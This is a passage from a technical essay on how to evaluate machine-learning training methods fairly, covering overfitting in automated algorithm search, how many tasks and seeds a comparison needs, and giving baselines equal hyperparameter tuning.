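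Some of the overfitting was visible in the code, since many failed programs hard-coded the dimensions of the search datasets and so could not run on any others. Goldie and colleagues report that the algorithms that did best on the search tasks generally did not transfer well. They highlight two that transferred unusually well, a language-model loss and a network for simple Atari-like games, and neither had been the best on its search tasks.

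They also compared the competitors' rankings across tasks. Groups of tasks that produced similar rankings on the search datasets no longer did so on the test datasets. They take this as proof that search scores are a poor substitute for test scores. They may be right, but each ranking contains only four competitors, and the correlation between two random orderings of four has a standard deviation of 0.58, so noise alone could explain the change.

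### Searching on more tasks

If agents fit their algorithms to a few search tasks, more varied tasks should help. Goldie and colleagues tested whether variety also helps when tuning the agent's instructions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the prompt for a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent 30 times to improve the test scores of the algorithms the agent found. They repeated this with 1, 5, 10 and 30 different DiscoGen tasks, keeping the number of rewrites the same so that only the variety changed. They then rated the four final prompts on DiscoBench, with separate scores for the ten domains that the tuning tasks came from and for four domains not used in tuning.

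| Tasks used for tuning | Tuned domains: search | Tuned domains: test | New domains: search | New domains: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

Test ratings rise steadily with the number of tasks a prompt was tuned on, while search ratings fluctuate. The 5-task prompt had the best search ratings in the tuned domains but came third of four on the test tasks. The prompts tuned on more tasks also gave broader advice about machine learning, whereas most of the one-task prompt was about scores in a single game, Breakout.

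The steady rise is less certain than it looks. In the tuned domains, only the 30-task prompt is clearly separate from the rest, with an interval of 1042–1093 against 967–1014 for the next best. In the new domains, even the intervals for 1 task and 30 tasks overlap slightly. Four scores would also be in increasing order by chance one time in 24, and the intervals don't include variation from the prompt search, which produced one final prompt per condition. The gain from 1 to 30 tasks was 102 points in the tuned domains and 41 in the new ones. Leakage may explain some of this difference, because DiscoGen draws its tuning tasks from the same datasets that DiscoBench uses in the ten tuned domains.

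Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect with far more tasks. They trained small language models on records of earlier searches so that the models would propose better improvements to programs and mathematical constructions. Going from 15 to 355 training tasks raised performance on held-out tasks by 14.1% on average. If the amount of training data also grew, the greater variety of tasks explains only part of the improvement.

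### How many tasks a guarantee needs

These experiments suggest that more tasks help, but not how many would be enough. Statistical theory gives an answer for the worst case. Suppose $K$ candidate methods are fixed in advance, and each gets a score between 0 and 1 on the same $T$ tasks, drawn independently from the search distribution $P$. For one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score on the $T$ tasks misses its true average over $P$ by $g$ or more:

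$$\Pr(\text{miss by at least } g) \le 2e^{-2Tg^2}.$$

The chance that this happens to at least one of the $K$ candidates is at most $K$ times as large. Setting $2Ke^{-2Tg^2}$ equal to a tolerated risk $\delta$ and solving for $g$ gives

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's measured score is within $g$ of its true one, including the winner's. For $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives these values:

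| Candidates $K$ | $g$ with 5 tasks | $g$ with 20 tasks | $g$ with 100 tasks | Tasks needed for $g = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 185 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 300 |
| 150 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 435 |
| 1,000 | above 1 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 530 |

With 150 candidates and five tasks, the guarantee is that a score on a scale from 0 to 1 is off by no more than 0.93, which is useless. Reducing that bound to 0.1 takes about 435 tasks. The number of candidates, $K$, matters much less than the number of tasks because it appears only inside a logarithm. Estimating the gain over a baseline to within 0.1 takes about 1,740 tasks, because the difference between two such scores can range from −1 to 1, and doubling the range quadruples the number of tasks needed.

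These figures assume the least favourable spread of scores, so fewer tasks are enough when scores vary little between tasks. The formula also holds only if the search didn't use these tasks to write the candidates. If it did, as Suwandi and colleagues point out, the guarantee has to cover every program the search could have written, not only the ones it did write. With separate selection tasks, $K$ is the number of finalists, and for a single method scored on fresh test tasks, $K$ is 1.

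In their own experiment, ten kernels competed on 50 selection tasks, and they calculated a limit on how much worse the chosen kernel could be than the best of the ten. This doubles the gap, because luck may have raised the chosen kernel's score and lowered the best one's. The resulting limit is 0.49 of the full range, and they rely on direct comparisons with the baselines instead. The 50 tasks came from only five families of mathematical functions, and the guarantee covers new tasks from those families. For a claim about new families, the relevant sample size would be closer to 5 than to 50.

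Older theory extends the argument to searches with infinitely many candidates, such as all the possible weights of a learned optimizer. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) studies a learner that uses several tasks to choose a set of assumptions for future tasks. Its bounds replace the count $K$ with a measure of how flexible the candidates are. It also shows that when tasks share useful structure, each one needs fewer examples as the number of tasks grows. Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden's *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* applies the same idea to using sample problems to choose an algorithm from a parameterized family, such as gradient descent with different step sizes. The number of sample problems needed grows with the family's flexibility and with the square of the precision required. A search over one step size therefore needs far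 fewer tasks than a search over arbitrary programs.

All these results apply to new tasks from $P$, not to a different target distribution $Q$. Suppose 70% of the target tasks resemble the search tasks and the method gains 2 points on them, while the other 30% are of a kind absent from the search and the method loses 5 points on them. The mean gain on the target is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.1$. A held-out set can reveal the 5-point loss only if it includes tasks of the unfamiliar kind.

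### Few-shot learning under domain shift

Researchers in few-shot learning faced this problem in the late 2010s. In a typical few-shot task, a model is given one or five labelled images from each of five new classes and must then classify more images from those classes. Researchers developed meta-learning methods by searching over thousands of these tasks, many of them drawn from mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The usual split used 64 classes for the search, 16 for selection and 20 for the test. The test classes were new, but their images also came from ImageNet.

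Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues compared several of these methods with a simple baseline in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier on the search classes, kept its learned features and fitted a new final layer to the few examples of each new class. A well-trained version of this baseline was competitive on mini-ImageNet, and it beat the meta-learning methods when they were all trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on bird photographs. Fitting a new layer adapts the classifier to the new images, while the meta-learned procedures had adapted to problems from mini-ImageNet.

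*Meta-Dataset*, published by Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues in 2020, made the test much broader. It combines ten image datasets, from handwritten characters to fungi, and varies the number of classes and examples. Eight of the datasets supply some classes for the search and others for testing. The other two, traffic signs and everyday scenes, appear only in the test, so the benchmark has only two independent test cases for a claim about entirely new datasets. Training on all eight instead of ImageNet alone helped most on drawings and characters, and helped little on several sets of natural photographs.

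More recent searches have done better when the test tasks differed from the search tasks in a stated way. Suwandi and colleagues searched on five families of functions, tested on six others and ran the whole search seven times with a group of three language models. Six of the seven winning kernels beat the strongest fixed baseline, and the average improvement across all seven was 3%. The winning kernels from seven further searches with GPT-6 Astra all beat it, by 5.8 to 11.2%. One winner from the first seven searches, which they examined more closely, also predicted better than a few-shot method that had learned its kernel as a neural network from the same search tasks. Repeating the search matters because a single success could have been luck.

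The same work shows why one held-out task is not enough. Among the kernels for atmospheric gases, the one that scored best on the test gas sulphur hexafluoride scored worse than the properly selected kernel on every stretch of the two CFC records. Testing on sulphur hexafluoride alone would therefore have led to choosing a kernel that handled the turning trends in the CFC records worse.

When each test takes little compute, researchers can use nearly as many held-out tasks as the theory recommends. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used language models to find algorithms that plan moves in games, and compared them with 15 established ones in more than 400 environments. These included human-designed games that the search had not used and program-generated games. Algorithms from several independent searches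 ranked near the top in both groups. They plan moves and don't train models, so this is only indirect evidence about training methods. The algorithm that Li and colleagues present in detail ranked first on all four parts of the benchmark, but they chose it because it was the most consistent result of the searches, so its ranking probably overstates its performance somewhat.

Tests on language models are much more expensive and usually narrower. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes an automated search that improved on GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics benchmarks and a few model settings, and the paper does not establish whether the improvements carry over to conversation, programming or tool use.

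## How many tasks and seeds a comparison needs

The worst-case bounds require hundreds of tasks, but a few dozen are often enough if you have an estimate of how much a method's gain varies. Even a few dozen is far more than the three to five datasets that *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) describes as typical of machine-learning papers.

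A measured average gain can miss $D_P$ through luck in the choice of tasks or luck in the training runs. Let $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ be the standard deviation of the true gain across tasks. Let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation, on a single task, of the gain measured from one pair of runs (one with the new method and one with the baseline). With $T$ tasks and $S$ seeds on each,

$$\text{Var}(\text{average gain}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{T \cdot S}.$$

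More seeds reduce only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ is 4 points and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 2:

| Tasks | Seeds per task | Pairs of runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.4 | ±10.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 2.3 | ±9.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.0 | ±2.1 |

Going from 5 to 100 seeds on three tasks takes 20 times the compute and barely reduces the standard error, while using 20 tasks with one seed each cuts it by more than half. The intervals differ even more than the standard errors because three tasks are too few to estimate $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ well.

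A researcher who counted only the seed noise in those 300 pairs would report a standard error of 0.12. That is correct for the claim that the method wins on these three tasks. For a claim about new tasks, the sample size is the number of tasks, and 0.12 is about 20 times too small.

The formula also gives a rough answer to how many are needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, a comparison needs about

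$$T = \frac{7.85\,(\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/S)}{\Delta^2}$$

tasks. For a 2-point gain in the example, that is about 40 tasks with one seed each, and no number of seeds brings it below 32.

With a fixed number of runs, one seed per task is best, but each new task also requires setup and baseline tuning. If that work takes as many resources as $c$ pairs of runs, the best number of seeds per task is $(\sigma_{\text{seed}}/\sigma_{\text{task}})\sqrt{c}$, which is 2 in the example when $c$ is 16.

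*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used formulas of the same kind to study leaderboards for AI agents. These leaderboards rank models, not training methods, but the lesson is similar. With the total number of tasks fixed, spreading them over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Adding tasks to a single benchmark, even infinitely many, would have raised reliability by at most 0.10, because most of the uncertainty came from testing the models with only two or three kinds of agent software.

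### How large seed noise is

Reinforcement learning researchers were among the first to measure seed noise carefully. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The curves differed enough to seem to come from two different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (t-test, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so finding one such split is less surprising than the p-value suggests. Even so, groups this small were the norm at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), no paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five runs.

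Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran several published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of the runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to become stable, but most papers had used three or five. Published scores had probably ranked two algorithms, DER and OTR, in the wrong order. They recommend replacing the median with the average of the middle half of all scores, which gives much narrower confidence intervals from the same runs.

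Changing the seed may not vary everything that affects the results. Bouthillier and colleagues retrained models on five tasks, including image classification and language understanding, 200 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. The choice of training and test examples contributed the most variance. The initial weights, often all that a new seed changes, generally contributed less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search contributed about as much as the initial weights.

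They also found that repeating runs with only the initialization changed soon stops helping. Even on the task where it helped most, no number of such runs was worth more than about two independent repetitions of the whole procedure, including tuning. Running a hundred seeds on three tasks has the same problem, because repetition can't average away the error from whatever stays fixed.

In simulations based on these tasks, comparing single runs identified a winner about 10% of the time when there was no difference between the methods, and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. With Bouthillier and colleagues' own rule, which counts how often the new method wins across 50 paired runs, these rates were about 5% and 30%.

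### Seed noise in language models

Language models add another source of noise because they usually pick their words partly at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran each of nine finished models 20 times on the same mathematics tests. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs and varied most on two competition tests with only 30 and 40 questions.

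They then re-evaluated published models under uniform conditions, with ten repetitions on AIME'24, a 30-question test. The small model R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7%. Other groups had used reinforcement learning to make Open-RS2 and DeepScaleR from it, and these scored 31.3% and 37.0%. Based on the reported spreads, Open-RS2's lead of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error of 2.9, while DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is more than three times its standard error. Like Open-RS2, most of the other models made from R1-Distill-1.5B showed no significant gain.

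These repetitions rerun the test but not the training, so DeepScaleR's lead doesn't show that the same recipe would produce such a good model again.

Retraining is expensive, so there is less evidence on how much results vary between training seeds, but several papers from 2026 report it. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests training recipes written by AI agents, with three training seeds per recipe. Most scores had a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points across seeds, but one recipe's programming score had a standard deviation of 6.9. With three seeds, the 95% interval for that score is ±17 points, so it is unclear whether the recipe helps or harms. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or recipe did. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026)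 compares close variants of a tool for interpreting neural networks. The same variant scored best with all three training seeds on only nine of 34 metrics, and a different variant scored best with each seed on another nine.

The most thorough paper is *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* by Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), who trained six small language models in 1,668 runs and wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. One method they tested trains the model on mathematics problems it is predicted to solve about half the time. At an equal budget of generated text, this method raised one model's accuracy by 1.7 points, averaged over 54 seeds, and another's by 0.8 points, averaged over 60 seeds.

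The reported interval for the smaller gain implies that the difference within a pair of runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A researcher would therefore need about 23 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With three pairs, the 95% interval would be roughly ±3.4 points, four times the gain.

### Pairing runs

Pairing can reduce seed noise without extra runs. Researchers start both methods from the same initial weights, show them the data in the same order and score them on the same questions to make their scores correlate. If both methods have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their scores have correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\sigma = 2$ points, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.8 points for independent runs and 1.4 for runs with a correlation of 0.75. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025)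 reports that pairing by question can allow researchers to detect differences several times smaller.

Using the same seeds for two methods doesn't guarantee that their scores will be correlated. Agarwal and colleagues ran one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics processors don't always carry out operations in the same order. Researchers should therefore check that the paired scores are correlated.

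Researchers should also avoid fixing a random choice across all repetitions and overlooking its effect on the results. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that starts from a random set of candidate solutions. The number of solved tasks had a standard deviation of 0.19 across four repetitions from one frozen set, but 2.24 across three fresh sets. Using one frozen set throughout only hides this variation. Much of it cancels out if both methods are given the same fresh set in each repetition.

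When seed noise is small, three pairs of training runs can be enough to rule it out as the cause of a gain. *PolicyLong* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to handle long texts, retraining with each method on the same three seeds. The average gain was 1.67 points, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 2.14. But all three pairs used the same 3-billion-parameter model and benchmark, so the interval reflects variation between seeds, not between tasks.

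### Intervals that resample tasks

A bootstrap interval estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To make one for the average gain on new tasks, a program draws $T$ tasks at random from the $T$ in the study, allowing repeats, then draws seeds within each task the same way and averages the gains. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the averages. If the tasks come in families, such as several versions of CIFAR-10, it should draw whole families.

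Many published confidence intervals are computed by resampling only the runs. Agarwal and colleagues also did this for their main intervals, because those intervals describe performance on a fixed set of games. In an appendix, they resampled the games as well, and the intervals became much wider, even with 55 games.

The bootstrap can't make up for having very few tasks. With three tasks and negligible seed noise, one resample in 27 consists of the task with the lowest gain three times. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the "95%" interval runs from the lowest gain to the highest. If gains are spread symmetrically, such an interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

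Language-model studies often train one model per seed and score it on many benchmarks. A lucky run then raises every score together, so the seed variance is divided by $S$, not by $T \cdot S$. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the full results for such a study, which compares a new method, MCPO, with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. For one base model, MCPO beat GRPO on all six benchmarks with all five seeds, by 6.5 points on average. The average gain per benchmark ranged from 3.0 to 12.1 points, and the average gain per seed from 3.1 to 9.5. The standard error of the overall gain is about 1.1 points if only the seeds vary, and 1.6 if the benchmarks are also treated as a sample.

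The gain is clear either way. But the six benchmarks all test the same trained models, so as evidence of how MCPO would do with other training data, they count as closer to one task than six.

Singh and colleagues found a 0.8-point gain that was significant in three separate studies when they counted only seed noise. All three studies used the same 200 test problems, and when they resampled the problems as well as the seeds, the interval for the gain reached zero each time. More seeds could not have reduced the uncertainty from using only 200 problems, so they scored the models from the last study on 1,543 other problems. The gain was again 0.8 points, and the interval excluded zero under both kinds of resampling.

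### Correcting for many comparisons

If a researcher tests ten variants that are no different from the baseline, each at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.012, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, where the threshold is 0.0167, but all three are significant under Holm.

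The same problem arises when a paper tests one method separately on 20 benchmarks and highlights the significant wins. A single test of the average gain avoids this, provided the researcher chose it in advance. These corrections limit how often a false winner appears significant, but they don't remove selection bias from the winner's score.

With few tasks, a new method's results may not be statistically significant even if it wins on every task. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for comparing two methods across datasets, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five datasets. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six datasets.

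### No significant gain is not equality

A comparison can fail to find a gain because there is none or because the test was too weak. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which 5 to 15 runs showed no significant difference between two algorithms, but more runs revealed one.

To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher first chooses a margin, such as 2 points, below which a difference wouldn't matter. The researcher then uses two one-sided tests to check that the true difference is above −2 and below +2. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. Singh and colleagues used these tests to compare standard GRPO with several dense rewards, which give credit for the intermediate steps of a solution. The intervals below are 95% intervals over seeds.

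| Dense reward | Difference from GRPO, in points | Significantly different? | Equivalent within ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sampled continuations per step | −3.3 (−4.3 to −2.4) | Yes | No |
| Variant modelled on VinePPO | −1.1 (−1.7 to −0.4) | Yes | Yes |
| One sampled continuation per step | −1.1 (−2.8 to +0.5) | No | No |
| Steps scored by a learned predictor | −0.4 (−1.2 to +0.3) | No | Yes |

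The two middle rows show the same average loss but support different conclusions. The VinePPO variant is slightly worse, by an amount that may not matter, whereas the result for the single continuation is inconclusive. A paper that reported only whether each difference was significant would have grouped the inconclusive result with the last row, where there is evidence that performance is nearly equal.

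The distinction matters whenever someone says that a gain failed to transfer. Hochlehnert and colleagues observed that a model called FastCuRL improved on AIME'24 but not significantly on the following year's test, AIME'25, and took this as a sign of overfitting. By their figures, the gain was 7.6 points on the first test and 4.7 on the second. The drop of 2.9 points is about equal to its standard error, so this comparison is only weak evidence that FastCuRL overfitted.

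Showing that a gain has disappeared takes more data than finding one. In the earlier example with $\sigma_{\text{task}} = 4$ and $\sigma_{\text{seed}} = 2$, a comparison needs about 170 tasks with one seed each to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good methods are within 1 point of each other.

### Tasks that nobody drew at random

All the task-level intervals above treat the tasks as a random sample, but researchers choose benchmark tasks because they are well known, cheap to run or likely to show the method at its best. A critic could therefore argue that the intervals describe a population of tasks that doesn't exist.

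Leaving out the variation between tasks does not avoid this problem, because a seeds-only interval for new tasks assumes that $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ is zero, which is much less plausible. If a gain varies by 4 points among tasks that researchers picked for convenience, it probably varies at least as much among the tasks that users will bring. The task-level interval is therefore best treated as a minimum for the real uncertainty. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that a limited set of AI capability benchmark tasks can support a limited generalization if the tasks were produced and sampled in a defensible way, but cannot support a claim about conditions that this process never represented.

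This reply doesn't help when the chosen tasks favour the new method. Suppose the average gain on tasks like the chosen ones is 3 points higher than on the target distribution. With 20 tasks and a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval contains the true average gain on the target distribution less than one time in five. With 100 such tasks it almost never does, because the interval is narrower but still centred about 3 points too high.

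Researchers can reduce this problem by listing the eligible tasks and drawing the test tasks from that list at random. The interval then has a definite meaning, though only for the tasks on the list.

Researchers can also try to explain why the gain varies. After their first five settings, Singh and colleagues noticed that selecting problems helped only when the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidate problems. They then made six predictions for new settings before running them, and five held. In four of those five, they predicted that the method would not help, which was the more common result anyway. But in two of the four, they kept the model and the problems the same and aimed the selection at harder problems, and the gain disappeared as predicted. With such a rule, a user can measure how hard the problems are for a new model and estimate whether the method will help,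 even though nobody sampled that model at random. So far, the evidence for the rule covers only small models learning mathematics, and the rule failed on one of the two Llama models they tried.

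## Giving the baseline the same tuning

Extra tasks and seeds make a measured gain more precise, but they can't correct for a baseline that nobody tuned. Almost every training method has hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. They usually try many values for a new method's settings but often run the baseline with values from an older paper. The measured gain then includes the benefit of the tuning as well as any benefit of the method.

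Weak baselines are also common where machine learning competes with older techniques. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers on partial differential equations, all of which reported that machine learning was faster than standard numerical methods. They found that 60 underreported how well the numerical methods perform.

### Fifty trials against the default

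Suppose a new method and the baseline are equally good. With either one, a randomly chosen setting gives 70% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between settings. A researcher tries 50 settings of the new method and keeps the best, which scores about $70 + 2.25 \times 3 = 76.7$. The baseline runs at its default setting, which scores 71.5, slightly above average. The new method appears 5.2 points better.

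The settings differ in quality, so the best one will score about 76.7 again with new seeds and new test examples. But this gain comes from the tuning, not the method, because 50 trials would have improved the baseline just as much.

The result on a new task depends on which methods are tuned on it. If a setting's scores on two tasks have a correlation of 0.3, the setting that won on the first task should score about $70 + 0.3 \times 6.75 = 72.0$ on the second.

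| Tuning on the new task | New method | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 71.5 | +0.5 |
| 50 trials for the baseline only | 72.0 | 76.7 | −4.7 |
| 50 trials for each | 76.7 | 76.7 | 0 |
| 50 trials for the new method only | 76.7 | 71.5 | +5.2 |

Testing on held-out tasks doesn't correct for an untuned baseline if the researcher tunes only the new method on each task. The researcher will measure a 5.2-point gain every time, so the gain will seem to transfer perfectly. But a user who adopts the published setting, or who tunes both methods, will see little or no gain.

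Good settings can differ even between closely related tasks. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tried 100 settings of NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, on two speech-recognition networks trained on the same recordings. The learning rates in the best 5% of settings barely overlapped between the two networks.

### Ways to share out the tuning

Giving both methods the same number of trials is the simplest rule, but it can still leave one better tuned. If earlier experiments showed that the new method works well with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01, a search within that range benefits from trials that weren't counted. Fifty trials also explore three settings much more thoroughly than seven, which matters if one method has more settings to tune. Giving both methods the same values is no fairer, because the best values can differ between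 methods. Wen and colleagues found that Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

Equal compute is a better rule when one method takes longer per step, but it makes the result depend on the hardware and the code. Kasimbeg and colleagues scored two versions of the optimizer Muon at 0.28 and 0.42, on a scale where 1 means the fastest on every task. Better settings accounted for 0.11 of the difference, and a different software framework and more efficient code accounted for the remaining 0.03.

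A stricter rule allows each method one fixed setting for all tasks. This measures what users get if they don't tune, but it penalizes a method that would do very well after a little tuning.

The most informative option is to report the best score a method can be expected to reach for every tuning budget. This doesn't require a separate experiment for each budget. If a researcher has tried $N$ random settings and sorted their scores from lowest to highest as $y_{(1)}, \dots, y_{(N)}$, the expected best of $k$ trials is

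$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, y_{(i)}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $y_{(i)}$ is the highest score in a random subset of size $k$. With scores of 60, 70, 72 and 80, the expected best score is 70.5 for one trial, 75.7 for two and 80 for all four.

Kasimbeg and colleagues estimated such curves for four optimizers, using 100 settings of each on nine training tasks. A run's score was the time allowed divided by the time it needed to reach a target quality, so a score of 2 means it took half the time allowed. If a run stopped short of the target, they extrapolated the time it would have needed, and gave it zero if that was more than twice the time allowed.

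| Optimizer | Settings to tune | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task | Share of settings that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

Muon wins if each task gets its own setting, and NAdamW wins if all nine tasks share one. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo is best. It runs AdamW in an inner loop and periodically makes a larger step in an outer one. A paper could therefore name any of three winners from the same runs, depending on its tuning rule. The scores for single settings are also somewhat inflated, because Kasimbeg and colleagues chose each setting for its results on the same nine tasks.

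### Architecture search and random baselines

The field learned much of this from neural architecture search, in which a program designs the layout of a network. In the late 2010s, papers usually compared the networks they found with hand-designed ones or with numbers from earlier papers. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of the search algorithm from that of the search space, the set of networks the algorithm may choose from. Experts had designed the popular search spaces so that most of the networks in them were good.

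In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) replaced the search algorithm with random sampling of networks and stopped training the weak ones early. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on two standard benchmarks, one for language modelling and one for image classification. They also tried random search with weight sharing, in which the candidates reuse the weights of one large network instead of each training from scratch. This version achieved the best result of any architecture search method on the language benchmark at the time.

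Antoine Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to eight search methods and five datasets in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019). They measured each method's relative improvement over random networks from its own search space,

$$100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the found network} - \text{average accuracy of random networks}}{\text{average accuracy of random networks}},$$

and trained both kinds of network in the same way. Many of the methods hardly beat the average random network. Yang and colleagues then varied the training recipe on one popular search space, adding tricks such as stronger data augmentation and longer training. The tricks affected accuracy more than the choice of network did. A paper that introduced a new search algorithm together with a better training recipe could easily have credited the algorithm with the recipe's gain.

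Later benchmarks let researchers compare search algorithms fairly with little compute. NAS-Bench-101 trained all of the roughly 423,000 networks in one small search space with a single recipe, three times each, and published the results as a table. A researcher can now simulate a search by looking up scores, repeat it hundreds of times and compare it with random search at the same budget. Random search was a strong baseline in these tests, but some algorithms, including an evolutionary one, beat it once the budget was large enough. The table covers only one image dataset, CIFAR-10, so NAS-Bench-201 later added two more for a different search space.

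The same check works for a search over training methods, as in Metoyer's comparison of evolved and random exploration rewards.

### What fair tuning did to optimizer speedups

Papers on new optimizers for language models have often claimed that their optimizer is twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues list such claims for Muon, Mars, Sophia and several others. They found that several of these papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a poorly tuned baseline alone could account for all of a typical claimed speedup.

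The researchers tuned all eleven optimizers the same way. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that helped, and continued until no single change helped. They repeated this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. After this tuning, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Optimizers that adjust each weight separately, such as Lion and Mars, averaged less than 1.2 times AdamW's speed. Those that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, such as Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters.

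Muon's claimed speedup of 2 would halve the training needed, while a speedup of 1.3 would cut it by 23%. Muon fell far short of the claim even on small models, so model size can't explain the shortfall. Soap's original claim of 1.4 was more modest and close to the speedup measured on small models. The further decline on larger models is less certain, given the conflicting results of Qiu and colleagues.

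Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also compared 11 methods, with extensive tuning and precise accounting of compute, but AdEMAMix and Mars came out ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight change. The most thorough tuning in the other benchmark used batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens (word fragments), while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Averaging over past gradients, as AdEMAMix and Mars do, helps most when small batches make the gradients noisy.

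Wen and colleagues instead attribute the results of the other benchmark's larger experiments, which used batches of a million tokens, to learning rates that came from smaller models. Those rates were several times lower than the best values Wen and colleagues found in their own tests. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Kasimbeg and colleagues, summarizing the same benchmark, note that AdEMAMix and Mars did particularly well with large batches. Until someone runs both protocols on the same models, Muon's ranking against these two depends on the setup.

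### AlgoPerf

The AlgoPerf competition tried to settle such disputes by fixing the rules before anyone submitted an entry. Each entry must train a set of networks to a target quality as quickly as possible on the same hardware. The tasks include translation, speech recognition, and predicting molecular properties. Entrants can change the way they update weights and put batches together, but not the network or the loss.

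There are two tracks. In the external-tuning track, entrants supply one range of settings for all tasks. The organizers sample several settings from it for each task and count the best run. In the self-tuning track, an entry gets no outside help, and any time it spends trying several settings during training counts against it. The 2026 version gives self-tuning entries 1.5 times as long as entries in the other track.

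The original competition also tested entries on held-out variants of its tasks, such as an image network with a different activation function. The organizers drew these variants at random after entries had closed. An entry that failed on a variant lost its credit for the corresponding original task. The top entries did well on the variants. This is good evidence that they didn't merely rely on settings memorized for particular networks, but the variants kept the original datasets, so it is little evidence of how the entries would perform in new domains.

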